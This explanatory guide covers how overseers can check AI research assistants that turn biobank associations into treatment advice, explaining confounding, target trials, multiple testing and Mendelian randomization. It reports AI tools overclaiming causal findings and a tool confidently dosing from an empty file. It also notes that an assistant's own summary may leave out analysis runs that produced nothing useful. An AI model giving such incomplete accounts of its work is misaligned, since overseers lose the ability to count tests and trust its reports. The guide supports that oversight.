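# Overseeing AI research assistants that turn observational associations into intervention recommendations

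## What these assistants do, and why a correlation is not yet advice

An AI research assistant is a language-model system that reads papers, analyses data and writes up conclusions with little step-by-step direction. In medicine, many of these systems work on biobanks, which are large stores of volunteers' biological samples, genetic data and health records. The best known, UK Biobank, enrolled about half a million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. An assistant searches such data for links between a trait (a vitamin in the blood, a protein, body weight) and a disease, and its report often ends by advising readers to change the trait, for example by raising a nutrient or blocking a protein. The overseer is the person or team who decides whether to pass the advice on or act on it. The recurring problem for overseers is that a report can identify a real link that doesn't justify its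 advice.

In this invented example, a biobank has blood samples from 40,000 volunteers and ten years of records on who died. An assistant sorts the volunteers by their blood level of some nutrient. Of the 10,000 people with the lowest levels, 800 died (8%). Of the other 30,000, 1,500 died (5%). The assistant correctly reports that people with low levels had a 60% higher risk of death. It adds that raising their levels to normal would prevent 300 deaths per 10,000 people, and it recommends a daily supplement.

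### Four claim levels

Four different kinds of claim lie between the count of deaths and the recommendation, and each requires something the previous one did not.

| Claim level | In the constructed case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | People with low levels died more often. | Sound measurements, and enough deaths to make luck an unlikely explanation |
| Causal effect of a trait | A low level itself shortens life. | Grounds for setting aside the other explanations of the link |
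| Effect of a named intervention | One tablet a day for five years lowers the death rate in people over 60 with low levels. | A stated dose, duration, group and comparison, and evidence that the tablet does this |
| Recommendation | People over 60 with low levels should take the tablet. | Harms, costs, alternatives, and what the people concerned want |

A claim can hold at one level and fail at the next. The nutrient might matter a great deal during childhood, in which case a tablet at 65 would come too late. Or the tablet might prevent some deaths but cause enough kidney damage that few people should take it. The levels also don't have to be established in order, because a good trial can show what the tablet does even if nobody ever works out whether the blood level was the reason.

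### Confounding, reverse causation and the coin toss

Suppose the volunteers with low levels include far more smokers, because smokers in this biobank eat less fruit. Splitting the same deaths by smoking then changes the association between low levels and death.

| | Deaths among smokers | Deaths among non-smokers | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level | 560 of 4,000 (14%) | 240 of 6,000 (4%) | 800 of 10,000 (8%) |
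| Other levels | 420 of 3,000 (14%) | 1,080 of 27,000 (4%) | 1,500 of 30,000 (5%) |

Among smokers, the death rate is the same at every nutrient level, and the same is true among non-smokers, so the nutrient has no effect here. The link between nutrient and death is an example of confounding, in which a common cause of the exposure and the outcome produces a link between them. An analyst can find it by comparing smokers with smokers, as the table does, but only with data on smoking, and no biobank records everything. In a real example from *MR-MAS* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), smoking is the exposure, and social and economic circumstances may account for part of its link with poor lung function.

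An association can also arise from reverse causation. A tumour can suppress a person's appetite and lower their nutrient level months before anyone diagnoses it. The blood test comes before the death in the records, so the low level looks like the cause, even though the disease lowered it.

Randomization deals with both. A trial could enrol the 10,000 people with low levels and assign each one by coin toss to the supplement or a placebo. About 2,000 of the 4,000 smokers would land in each arm. Everything else would also split roughly evenly, including undiagnosed tumours and factors nobody thought to measure, and an illness that began later could not affect which arm someone was in. If the nutrient did nothing, about 400 people would die in each arm over ten years. If the assistant's prediction were right, about 250 would die in the supplement arm. Chance can still skew the result, so a trial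 that counts deaths needs thousands of people and a lot of time.

### What genetic data add

Many assistants work with genes because genes offer a partial substitute for the random assignment used in trials. They start from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which scans the genome for variants that go with a trait. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a GWAS that an NVIDIA assistant ran on hospital data from 286,422 people in Taiwan, of whom 109,782 had high blood pressure. For each variant, the software tested whether carriers had the condition more often than non-carriers. With so many tests, some results will look strong by chance, so geneticists require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the usual 0.05 divided by a million. The strongest signal was at a gene called *FGF5*, with a p-value of around 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a p-value that small is only evidence of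 an association between a stretch of DNA and a diagnosis.

Staff had to approve the plan for selecting patients and the launch of each analysis, and the assistant saw only summaries of the data. The statistical test was routine, and staff helped most with defining high blood pressure. The assistant had used blood-pressure readings, while the hospital's experts used diagnosis codes and prescriptions, and the assistant labelled as patients 3,950 people whom the experts had labelled healthy. Nearly three quarters of those people did have readings above the clinical threshold, so the assistant wasn't obviously wrong, but someone had to notice the disagreement and settle it.

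Mendelian randomization (MR) uses GWAS results to investigate whether a trait causes an outcome. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene at random, so chance determines who inherits a variant that slightly lowers a nutrient level from conception, and later smoking or illness cannot change who has it. If carriers also die earlier, that suggests the lower nutrient level shortens life, provided that the variant does not affect survival in any other way. MR estimates the trait's effect on the outcome by, roughly, dividing the variant's effect on the outcome by its effect on the trait. *Genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomization for informing disease therapeutics* summarizes MR evidence that supports obesity, blood pressure and smoking as causes of coronary heart disease and counts against C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. MR can support a causal effect of a trait,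 but it does not test a tablet meant to change that trait.

### The systems in use

*MRAgent* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) automates this method from the choice of question onward. A user types in a disease, such as back pain. The program fetches papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and a language model picks out traits that researchers have linked with the disease. The program then looks for pairs that nobody has yet studied with MR, searches a public collection of GWAS results for suitable data, and runs the calculation in a standard statistics package. A user who already has a hypothesis can skip the literature search and name both the exposure and the outcome. The program produces PDF reports with plots and an interpretation written by the language model. The ClawHub listing for an installable version, *LLM-powered automated Mendelian Randomization for causal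 discovery in biomedical research*, gives a running time of tens of minutes to hours. A person can open and edit the intermediate files between steps, but by default the program runs without stopping. Preferring unstudied pairs makes sense for discovery, but it means the overseer will often have no earlier MR result to compare with the new one.

In October 2026 Wei and colleagues published a more complete system of this kind, MR-MAS. It takes a research objective, passes the work through six language-model roles, one of which imitates peer review, and returns a draft paper. Across four underlying models, a run took 49 minutes on average and cost $3.60, of which $2.25 went to writing the paper and $0.82 to the MR analysis. The user can let it run unattended or switch on checkpoints to approve or repeat each main stage.

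Wei and colleagues also ran both systems on ten trait pairs for which earlier evidence had made a causal link implausible or ruled it out. MRAgent reported a positive causal finding for three of them and MR-MAS for none. These results deserve some caution because Wei and colleagues built one of the two systems. In a more informative test, they fed the data from MRAgent's three positive cases into MR-MAS, which then reported a positive finding for two of them. Much of the disagreement had come from how each system chose and prepared its data, which an overseer can't see by reading only the conclusion.

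Phylo sells a product built on Biomni, a general biomedical agent. Phylo's *Turning UK Biobank’s 500,000-Person Cohort Into Therapeutic Hypotheses with an AI Agent* (2026) describes a workflow that takes the name of a trait and produces a PDF report with a ranked list of drug targets within minutes. The workflow uses published results from 394,841 UK Biobank participants, which show for each gene whether people with rare, damaging variants differ in the trait. For example, the report labels a gene "inhibit" if people with a damaged copy weigh less and "activate" if they weigh more. A person names the trait at the start and reads the report at the end.

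Phylo's demonstration on body-mass index and obesity produced 178 genes from 308,413 tests. Only 19 passed the strictest correction for the number of tests, and another 18 passed a looser one. The remaining 141 met only an exploratory threshold of p < 0.0001, which about 31 of the tests would meet by chance even if no gene affected weight. Phylo says these 141 genes need confirmation elsewhere, and also advises replication in more diverse populations, since about 94% of UK Biobank's participants have European ancestry. But two of the five top-scoring genes, both marked high priority, come from the exploratory group, because statistical strength makes up only 35% of the score.

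The top gene, *MC4R*, is a success. The workflow labeled it "activate", and a drug that activates it is already approved for certain rare genetic forms of obesity. The fourth, *IRS1*, shows the gap between an association and a recommendation. Its label is "inhibit", because people with damaged copies weigh less. But a one-word label can't convey the risk that Phylo points out: the genetic signals near *IRS1* also point towards insulin resistance, so a drug that copied the effect might make people thinner but sicker.

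*OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) is the least specialized of the three older systems. A scientist enters a question in ordinary language and attaches data files. The program then goes through ten rounds, by default, of forming hypotheses, writing and running code, and searching PubMed. It ends with a report that may propose follow-up experiments. A run usually costs less than $10. The scientist is involved mainly before and after the run, although a newer mode allows feedback along the way.

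Roberts and colleagues conclude that expert oversight remains necessary, particularly for causal inference. In a study of Alzheimer's blood tests, using data from 325 people, the assistant's final run agreed with an independent human analysis about which marker best predicted amyloid in the brain. Getting to that result took ten runs. In earlier runs, the assistant had read blank cells as zeros, so people with no brain-scan result were counted as negative, and it had treated duplicate records as separate people. In another study, of brain cells, it built part of its proposed mechanism on a gene whose activity differed by about 1%, because the difference was statistically significant.

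### Cheap analysis, slow trials

Researchers could run Mendelian randomization (MR) quickly before these agents existed. *Using the MR-Base platform to investigate risk factors and drug targets* describes a free website that already let people explore millions of possible causal links. Language models have since removed most of the remaining labour of thinking of pairs of variables to test, writing the code and drafting the paper. They are also starting to take over the work of finding the right variables in a dataset. *An Agentic System for Automated Data Curation and Analysis in Large-Scale Biobanks* presents an agent that translates clinical concepts into UK Biobank's data fields and then carries out the statistical plan.

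At MR-MAS's average price, a thousand analyses cost $3,600. They take 34 days if run one after another, and far less in parallel. If none of the thousand pairs has any causal connection and each gets a single, otherwise flawless test at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will still come out "significant", each with a fluent draft paper. Testing even one of those 50 properly could require a trial like the one above, with 10,000 people and a ten-year wait that the new software does not shorten.

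Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, warn of "high-throughput, low-validation science", in which agents produce results faster than people can check them. In one of their examples, a tool that reads a patient's genes to advise on medicines was given an empty file. It reported that everything was normal and recommended doses for 51 drugs. Its developers have since changed it to stop with an error instead. Software written by hand could have the same fault, as Corpas and colleagues say, but agents let people write and share tools faster than anyone can audit them. Readers of the output may not catch the mistakes either, because an analysis can look plausible and still contain errors of method that a non-expert cannot see, as *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* warns.

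*Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between data, information, evidence and practice. A language model's output is information. It becomes evidence only after someone has appraised the methods and judged whether the result applies to the patients in question, and that work has sped up much less than the writing has.

There is a cost on the other side too, because some of these leads are true and every year of delay on a true one leaves people without a treatment. The standard example is PCSK9, a protein that affects LDL cholesterol. As Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026), in *DrugTargetWorld*, recount, family and population studies picked it out as a target, and people with variants that weaken it showed the benefit for the heart before the trials of PCSK9 drugs had reported. They also cite an analysis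 in which drug mechanisms with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from first human trials to the market. If 10 of every 100 unsupported programmes succeed, that means 26 of every 100 supported ones. (The ratio is itself an association, and companies may push harder on programmes they already believe in.)

Assistants might find more such leads, and sooner. Researchers using Google's hypothesis-generating system found new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia that held up in laboratory tests, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, although success in cells doesn't show that a drug will help patients. A quick negative result is also useful if it spares ten thousand volunteers from needlessly taking tablets for a decade. These benefits depend on whether an assistant can tell the causal leads from the rest. Margolis and colleagues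 tested nine agents on simulated biobanks where the right answers were known, and found that none could do this reliably.

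## Fixing the question and testing the association

### Writing the trial first

Before an assistant opens any data, the overseer should write down the randomized trial that would answer the question. Epidemiologists call this the target trial, and they specify it as if they were about to recruit participants, then try to imitate it with observational data. Some of the systems described above start with only a disease or trait, so an overseer who skips this step may never find out which question the assistant answered.

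The question "Does vitamin D prolong life?" is too vague to test in a trial. Trialists would have to choose a form of the vitamin, a dose, a group of people and a duration, and these choices can change the answer. *Non-skeletal health effects of vitamin D supplementation* reports that pooled trial results differed between vitamin D3 and vitamin D2, and *Meta-Analysis of Long-Term Vitamin D Supplementation on Overall Mortality* reports that they differed between trials shorter and longer than three years.

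The 2025 TARGET statement is a checklist for observational studies that imitate a trial. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues ask researchers to describe each element of the trial alongside what stands in for it in the data. The table below does this for one version of the vitamin D question. Its last column uses a UK Biobank study of 397,737 people, *About the associations of vitamin D deficiency and biomarkers* (Sha, Gwenzi and colleagues, 2023). They were studying inflammation and weren't trying to imitate a trial, but an assistant working with the same variables would face the same gaps.

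| Element | One possible trial | The UK Biobank study |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults over 60 with a blood level below 50 nmol/L who have taken no vitamin D for a year | Volunteers aged 37 to 73 with a blood test, whatever their level |
| Intervention and dose | 2,000 units of vitamin D3 a day | None; the exposure is a blood level, measured once |
| Comparator | No vitamin D supplement | People with a different blood level |
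| Assignment | Random | None; the analysts adjusted for background, lifestyle and body weight |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | Enrolment in the biobank |
| Outcome | Death from any cause | Death from any cause, from national records |
| Duration | Five years | A median of 12.7 years |
| Estimand | Difference in five-year risk of death between people told to take the tablet and people told not to, whether or not they comply | Ratio of death rates between people with low and sufficient levels |

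The most serious problem is in the intervention row. A blood level depends on sunlight, body fat, diet and illness as well as on tablets, so even a flawless analysis of this exposure would reach only the second claim level, a causal effect of the trait. There is also a problem in the eligibility row. *Vitamin D Status and Mortality* reports that only 12.7% of participants in VITAL, a large American trial of vitamin D, started below 50 nmol/L, so the trial's result mostly concerns people who already had enough.

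The estimand (the exact quantity the analysis is meant to estimate) also has to specify how to count people who stop taking the tablets. The version in the table counts them in the group they started in, which gives what trialists call an intention-to-treat effect. The per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had complied, may be larger, but estimating it means accounting for the reasons people stop, such as feeling ill. Cashin and colleagues also ask for absolute as well as relative effects where both apply. A 30% lower risk of death prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 people if 10% would otherwise die, but only 3 if 1% would.

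Filling in the checklist doesn't guarantee a sensible question. *Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL*, a 2026 study of an inherited stroke disease, follows TARGET and includes the table. It lists the treatment as "Change the NOTCH3 mutation", which no doctor could prescribe to these patients. It lists the assignment as "Randomized", even in the column for the observational data. A language model could produce a table like that in seconds. Cashin and colleagues designed TARGET to improve reporting, not to grade a study's quality, so someone still has to check whether anyone could carry out what the rows describe. They also didn't write it for studies that use instrumental variables, as Mendelian randomization does.

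There is decent evidence that the approach works for drugs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 imitations with the trials they copied. The results had a correlation of 0.58, which rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the imitation closely followed the trial's design. However, 93% of the pairs concerned drugs, and the review excluded lifestyle interventions, so it provides little evidence about nutrients. Only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered protocol, and many of the analysts could have known the trial's result before they started. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because no analysis of records can reproduce random assignment or blinding.

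### Counting the analyses

Suppose an assistant tests 1,000 links between nutrients and diseases, of which 20 are real. Each test has 80% power, meaning it has that chance of detecting a real link, and the threshold is again p < 0.05. The assistant will find about 16 of the 20 real links, along with about 49 false positives (5% of the other 980). About three quarters of its 65 positive results are therefore wrong, even if every test was free of bias.

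A stricter threshold removes the false hits but loses real ones as well:

| p-value threshold | Real effects found (of 20) | False hits (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 49 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.00005 (0.05 ÷ 1,000) | 2 | Almost certainly none |

False discovery control is a compromise that limits the expected share of false hits among the results the analyst keeps. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For 1,000 tests and a 5% share, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0005 for the tenth smallest and 0.005 for the hundredth. The analyst keeps every result up to and including the last p-value within its limit.

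Replication often works better. If a second, independent dataset has the same power, about 13 of the 16 real effects will pass again at 0.05, along with only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones. However, a bias present in both datasets will replicate as reliably as a real effect.

All these methods need an accurate count of the tests, which is larger than it looks because each variation of an analysis is another test. An analyst who gets p = 0.20 can drop a few survey years, look only at women, or move the cut-off for a "low" level. With ten independent variations, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 when there is no real association is about 40%. Real variations overlap, which lowers the figure, but an assistant can try hundreds of them in a morning.

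A fixed analysis plan closes most of these routes. Before the assistant sees any outcomes, the overseer records how it will define the exposure and outcome, which people and years it will include, what it will adjust for, and which single result is the main one. Later changes are fine if they are dated and explained. The overseer also needs a log of every analysis run, including those that failed or were abandoned. The log should come from the machine that executes the code, because the assistant's own summary may omit runs that produced nothing useful. An overseer who had only OpenScientist's final report on Alzheimer's blood tests, for example, could not have counted the runs that came before it.

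### The flood of formulaic papers

Many people already test the same dataset without keeping a common count of their tests. One such dataset is NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which interviews, examines and takes blood from around 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that linked one predictor in NHANES to one health condition, and found 341. The yearly count averaged 4 from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

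Depression was the most commonly studied condition, with 28 papers each reporting a significant link, nearly always to a different factor. None had corrected for the tests in the other papers. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one family of tests, 13 links remained significant. The link to blood levels of vitamin D was among the 15 that did not.

That figure depends on the method. Suchak and colleagues used the Benjamini–Yekutieli version of false discovery control, which is about four times as strict as the usual version for 28 tests because it allows for any kind of dependence between the tests. All 28 would survive the usual version, since every paper had a p-value below 0.05. But 28 is surely too low a count, because researchers rarely publish tests that find no link. The 341 papers used 169 different predictors. If researchers had tested all 169 against depression and the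 unpublished tests had found no link, the same 13 would survive the usual version. So "about half" is a reasonable summary, though passing the correction shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Suchak and colleagues also found signs of slicing. Of 14 papers about one inflammation index, 10 used only some of the available years. Two of those 10 tested the index against diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, when both could have used 1999–2020. There could be a legitimate reason in any single case, but the papers tended not to give one.

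In a follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) fitted a trend to the publications from each of 36 health datasets between 2014 and 2022 and projected it forward. Publications rose well above the projection for nine datasets, including NHANES, UK Biobank and FinnGen, a Finnish genetic project. Those nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend predicted. FinnGen papers grew 5.5-fold in three years, and the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17% to 31%. This fits the surge of superficial Mendelian randomization papers that Byrne and Stender (2025) describe in *More science friction for less science fiction*.

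Both studies show that output jumped, and the first also documents weak statistics, but neither measured whether anyone used AI. The argument that AI played a part rests on the timing, the increasingly uniform titles and the fact that AI tools would make such papers easy to produce. The timing fits imperfectly, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and can't explain why the NHANES count had already multiplied that year. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish paper mills, which sell manuscripts to order, from individuals working with language models, and that some of the growth may be legitimate. UK Biobank, for instance, has released a lot of new data, and the titles of papers using it changed much less than those for the other datasets. The 11,577 papers are the excess over a forecast, and not all of them are necessarily bad.

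Overseers have to deal with the flood of papers, whoever wrote them. An assistant that searches PubMed may find twelve papers linking a nutrient to a disease and report that the evidence is consistent, even though all twelve use data from the same survey. An overseer should count them as roughly one piece of evidence, because they share the survey's flaws.

### Who is in the comparison, and when the clock starts

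A link that remains after the count may still have a cause other than the nutrient. For supplements and vitamin levels, the usual alternative explanation is the healthy-user effect. People who take vitamins or have high vitamin levels also tend to exercise more, smoke less and see a doctor sooner.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Age-specific benefits of Vitamin D and its association with mortality*, followed 47,478 NHANES participants. Those with vitamin D levels above 75 nmol/L died at 64% of the rate of those below 50 nmol/L (hazard ratio 0.64). They were also slimmer and better educated, and about 34% had household incomes of $75,000 or more, compared with 16% of the low group. The analysis adjusted for these differences. According to the methods section, it also adjusted for smoking, alcohol and physical activity, but all three are missing from the list of adjustments under the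 results. The paper nevertheless concludes that people aged 40 to 59 may benefit from supplements, although the analysis compared blood levels, not supplement use. An overseer can catch both problems by reading the adjustment list and the exposure definition, without rerunning the analysis.

Another mistake is to compare people already on a treatment with people who never took it. Anyone whom the treatment harmed early has died or stopped, so the remaining users look hardy. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an early study of hormone therapy found less heart disease among users, while a later randomized trial found more. Other researchers reanalysed the original data, comparing women starting the therapy with women not starting it, and also found a higher risk. The remedy is to include only new users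 who took none of the treatment for a period beforehand.

Immortal time is a stretch of follow-up in which someone cannot die, because the analyst's definition requires them to be alive. In a constructed example, a tablet does nothing and 5% of people die each year. An assistant defines "users" as people who kept collecting the tablet for two years but starts the clock at the first prescription, so every user survives the first two years by definition. After five years, 14% of users have died, compared with 23% of people who never had a prescription, and the tablet appears to cut deaths by 37%.

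Errors in real studies can be just as large. In an ovarian cancer example that Hansford and colleagues cite, a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 for a course of chemotherapy, while an analysis of the same data that imitated a proper trial gave 1.12. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias caused by their design. The 2026 article gives the figure as over 75%.

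Vitamin D studies can have this problem when they group people by a level reached later. *A Narrative Review of the Evidence for Variations in Serum 25-Hydroxyvitamin D* describes American veterans who "achieved" a moderate level and had a hazard ratio for death of 0.59. Anyone who achieves a level has to live long enough to take the test that shows it, so an overseer should check when follow-up began before using the ratio.

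The target trial prevents this error if eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up all fall on the same day. That is harder when analysts can't tell on the first day which treatment plan a patient will follow, as when comparing surgery within six months of a cancer diagnosis with no surgery. They can instead copy each patient into both groups, stop following each copy once the patient departs from that group's plan, and reweight the remaining copies to make up for those removed. A patient who dies in the second month without having had surgery then counts as a death in both groups. Confounding can still bias the comparison, with or without this copying.

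### Who volunteered

UK Biobank invited about nine million people, and 5.5% joined. They were healthier and better educated than the population they came from, according to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*. This difference biases estimates of how common a disease is, and it can also create associations between unrelated traits.

In another constructed population of 100,000, half take supplements, half are in good health, and the two are unrelated. Among people with neither trait, 2% volunteer. The figure is 6% for people with one trait and 10% for people with both. The biobank ends up with these 6,000 volunteers:

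| | Good health | Poor health | Share in good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take supplements | 2,500 | 1,500 | 62.5% |
| Take none | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |

Supplements now look harmful. This error comes from who joins the biobank, so a larger one would not help. Other patterns of volunteering could make a useless supplement look beneficial.

Genetic data show that something like this happens. Variants on chromosomes other than X and Y should not be associated with a person's sex, but in UK Biobank some are. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* attributes this to the variants having different effects on men's and women's willingness to take part, since no known biological mechanism could explain the associations.

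Analysts can partly correct for volunteer bias by giving more weight to participants from groups that rarely joined. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) used this approach and found that nearly all the associations between demographic traits were biased, and a few changed direction. Genetic associations seem less affected. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* found that weighting mostly changed the size of effects and not their direction, although Mendelian randomization estimates involving education, diet, smoking and body-mass index shifted noticeably.

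Weighting can only use characteristics recorded for the wider population. In Norway, where registers cover everyone, *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* compared mothers who joined a large cohort with all eligible mothers. Weighting removed 93% of the bias in averages but only 75% of the bias in associations. An assistant's report on UK Biobank should therefore give weighted and unweighted results side by side. If they differ a lot, volunteer bias may have distorted the association, though a small difference doesn't rule this out.

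### Negative controls, siblings and the E-value

A negative control is a comparison that should show no association. Even if a vitamin prevents heart disease, there is no obvious reason it would prevent car crashes, so a lower crash rate among people with high levels of the vitamin would suggest that they are simply richer or more careful. *Quality of observational studies of clinical interventions*, a review of studies in leading medical journals, found that negative controls were the most frequent omission.

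The vitamin D study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues reports accidental deaths, which can serve as a negative control, although the study didn't present them that way. The hazard ratio for accidental death between high and low vitamin D levels was a reassuring 0.96, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.50. That range includes the study's main result of 0.64, so the accident data can't rule out a bias large enough to explain the whole finding. Accidents also include falls, which vitamin D might conceivably affect through bone and muscle. The hazard ratio for chronic lung disease was 0.63, about the same as for death overall, which is a concern because the analysis may not have adjusted for smoking.

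The control can also be an exposure. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* examines whether people who had the shingles vaccine were less likely to develop dementia, then repeats the analysis with the flu vaccine. If health-conscious people get both vaccines and also get less dementia, both vaccines should appear protective to a similar degree. Similar results would therefore suggest bias, unless the flu vaccine itself protects the brain. If the flu vaccine shows no association with dementia, the overseer has evidence only against biases that would affect both comparisons.

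Sibling comparisons help control for family background. Full siblings share parents, usually a childhood home, and on average half of the genetic variation that differs between people. Suppose the biobank in the first example has 1,000 pairs in which only one sibling has a low nutrient level. If the nutrient accounts for the whole gap between the 8% and 5% death rates, about 80 of the siblings with low levels and 50 of the others should die. If upbringing accounts for the gap, the two numbers should be close. The comparison can't rule out causes that differ between siblings, such as smoking or existing illness. Errors in the blood test also matter more, because siblings tend to have similar levels and a larger share of the difference between them is noise. Pairs with different levels are also scarce, so the estimates are often imprecise. If the association disappears among siblings, family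 background may explain it, or the data may be too poor to show it.

The E-value puts a number on the confounding that nobody measured. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define it as the minimum strength of association, as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

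E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. A risk ratio of 0.70 becomes 1.43, and the E-value is 1.43 + √(1.43 × 0.43), or about 2.2. A confounder that was 2.2 times as common in one group and multiplied the risk of death by 2.2 could produce the entire link. If either association were weaker than that, the other would have to be stronger.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' hazard ratio of 0.64 has an E-value of 2.5. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, which here happens to be 0.70, so the answer is 2.2. (The formula treats a hazard ratio as a risk ratio, which is acceptable when fewer than about 15% of people have the outcome, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. About 13% of this cohort died.)

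Whether 2.2 is a lot depends on which confounders the study left out. If a confounder multiplies the risk of death by a and is b times as common in one group, it can shift the result by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). Suppose smoking triples the risk of death and is 1.4 times as common among people with low vitamin D. The factor is 1.24, which would move 0.64 only to 0.79, so smoking alone would not explain the finding. Suppose instead that being too frail to go outdoors quadruples the risk and is 2.5 times as common in the low group. The factor is 1.82, and the apparent benefit could disappear. These inputs are invented, but an overseer can ask the assistant to find real ones.

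VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, offer no cut-off for a good E-value and warn that even a large one is weak evidence when several important confounders are missing. Some researchers use a cut-off anyway. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, on cannabis and birth defects, cites 1.25 as the level above which E-values generally indicate a causal effect, but even a risk ratio of 1.05 has an E-value above that level.

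The E-value also covers only confounding. The useless tablet in the immortal-time example had a risk ratio of 0.63, which gives an E-value of about 2.6, higher than the vitamin D study's.

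## How a Mendelian randomization estimate is made and what it assumes

Mendelian randomization (MR) tries to avoid confounding by comparing people whose exposure differs because of an inherited genetic variant, whereas adjustment and E-values deal with confounding already in the data.

### How far inheritance resembles a coin toss

Chance decides which children inherit a parent's variant, so two siblings who differ in it are much like two people in different arms of a randomized trial. *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* (Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2023) explains that the assignment is truly random only among people whose parents have the same genes. Most Mendelian randomization studies compare unrelated people, so they rely on the variant being equally common in families of every kind.

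That is often close to true, but there are three common exceptions. Variants that let adults digest milk are more common in northern Europe, so they are correlated with other differences between north and south. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them, which can bring the genes for two unrelated traits together in the same families. And a parent's genes can affect a child through the home environment. If a variant makes mothers more likely to smoke, their children breathe more smoke and are also more likely to carry the variant. These problems are worst for exposures with a strong social pattern, such as education or diet. Comparing siblings largely removes them but usually makes the estimate less precise.

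Chance also determines who inherits the variant, not who gets the exposure, and carriers are subject to all the variant's other effects from conception onwards. Early deaths and volunteer bias can later make carriers and non-carriers less comparable.

### Three conditions

A variant can serve as an instrument, or stand-in for the exposure, if it meets three conditions. Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues (2021) set them out in *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*, which explains the standard reporting checklist for MR:

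- **Relevance:** the variant predicts the exposure.
- **Independence:** the variant and the outcome have no common cause, such as ancestry.
- **Exclusion:** the variant affects the outcome only through the exposure.

Pleiotropy, a variant's influence on more than one trait, violates exclusion only in some cases. If a variant raises body weight, and the extra weight raises blood pressure, the variant is still a valid instrument for studying the effect of weight on heart disease. It stops being valid if it also affects heart disease by a path that bypasses weight.

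Analysts can test only relevance directly. They can sometimes show that independence or exclusion is false, but never that either is true. *Falsification of the instrumental variable conditions in Mendelian randomization studies* (Guo, Diemer and colleagues, 2023) used a test that checks for results that would be impossible if the conditions held. Suppose 70% of carriers have a low nutrient level and heart disease, while 60% of non-carriers have a low level and no heart disease. If chance gave both groups the same mix of people and the variant affects heart disease only through the nutrient, then at least 70% of people would develop heart disease at a low level and at least 60% would not. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the two conditions must be false.

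Guo and colleagues applied this test in UK Biobank to 1,077 variants proposed as instruments for six exposures, with coronary artery disease as the outcome. Every variant passed individually, but this is weak reassurance because only an extreme pattern fails. When they combined the variants for each exposure into a score, every score except vitamin D's failed. But a score can fail only if more than half the people in some score group share the same narrow band of exposure and the same outcome, which would be surprising for variants that explain a modest part of a trait. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that small groups can fail by chance and that dividing a continuous exposure into bands can itself cause a failure.

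### One variant, worked through

In this constructed example, each copy of a variant raises a nutrient level by 0.10 standard deviations (SD). It also raises the log odds of a disease by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.005. (An increase of 0.02 in the log odds means about 2% higher odds.) The Wald ratio divides the effect on the disease by the effect on the exposure:

0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20 per SD.

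That corresponds to an odds ratio of e^0.20, or 1.22. Dividing the standard error by 0.10 as well gives 0.05, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.11 to 1.35. This shortcut assumes the effect on the nutrient is known exactly.

Suppose that half of the variant's effect on the disease comes from raising blood pressure independently of the nutrient. The nutrient then accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.02, and its true effect is 0.10 per SD, an odds ratio of about 1.11. Before rounding, this falls just outside the confidence interval. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so a study with four times as many people would produce an interval half as wide around the same wrong estimate.

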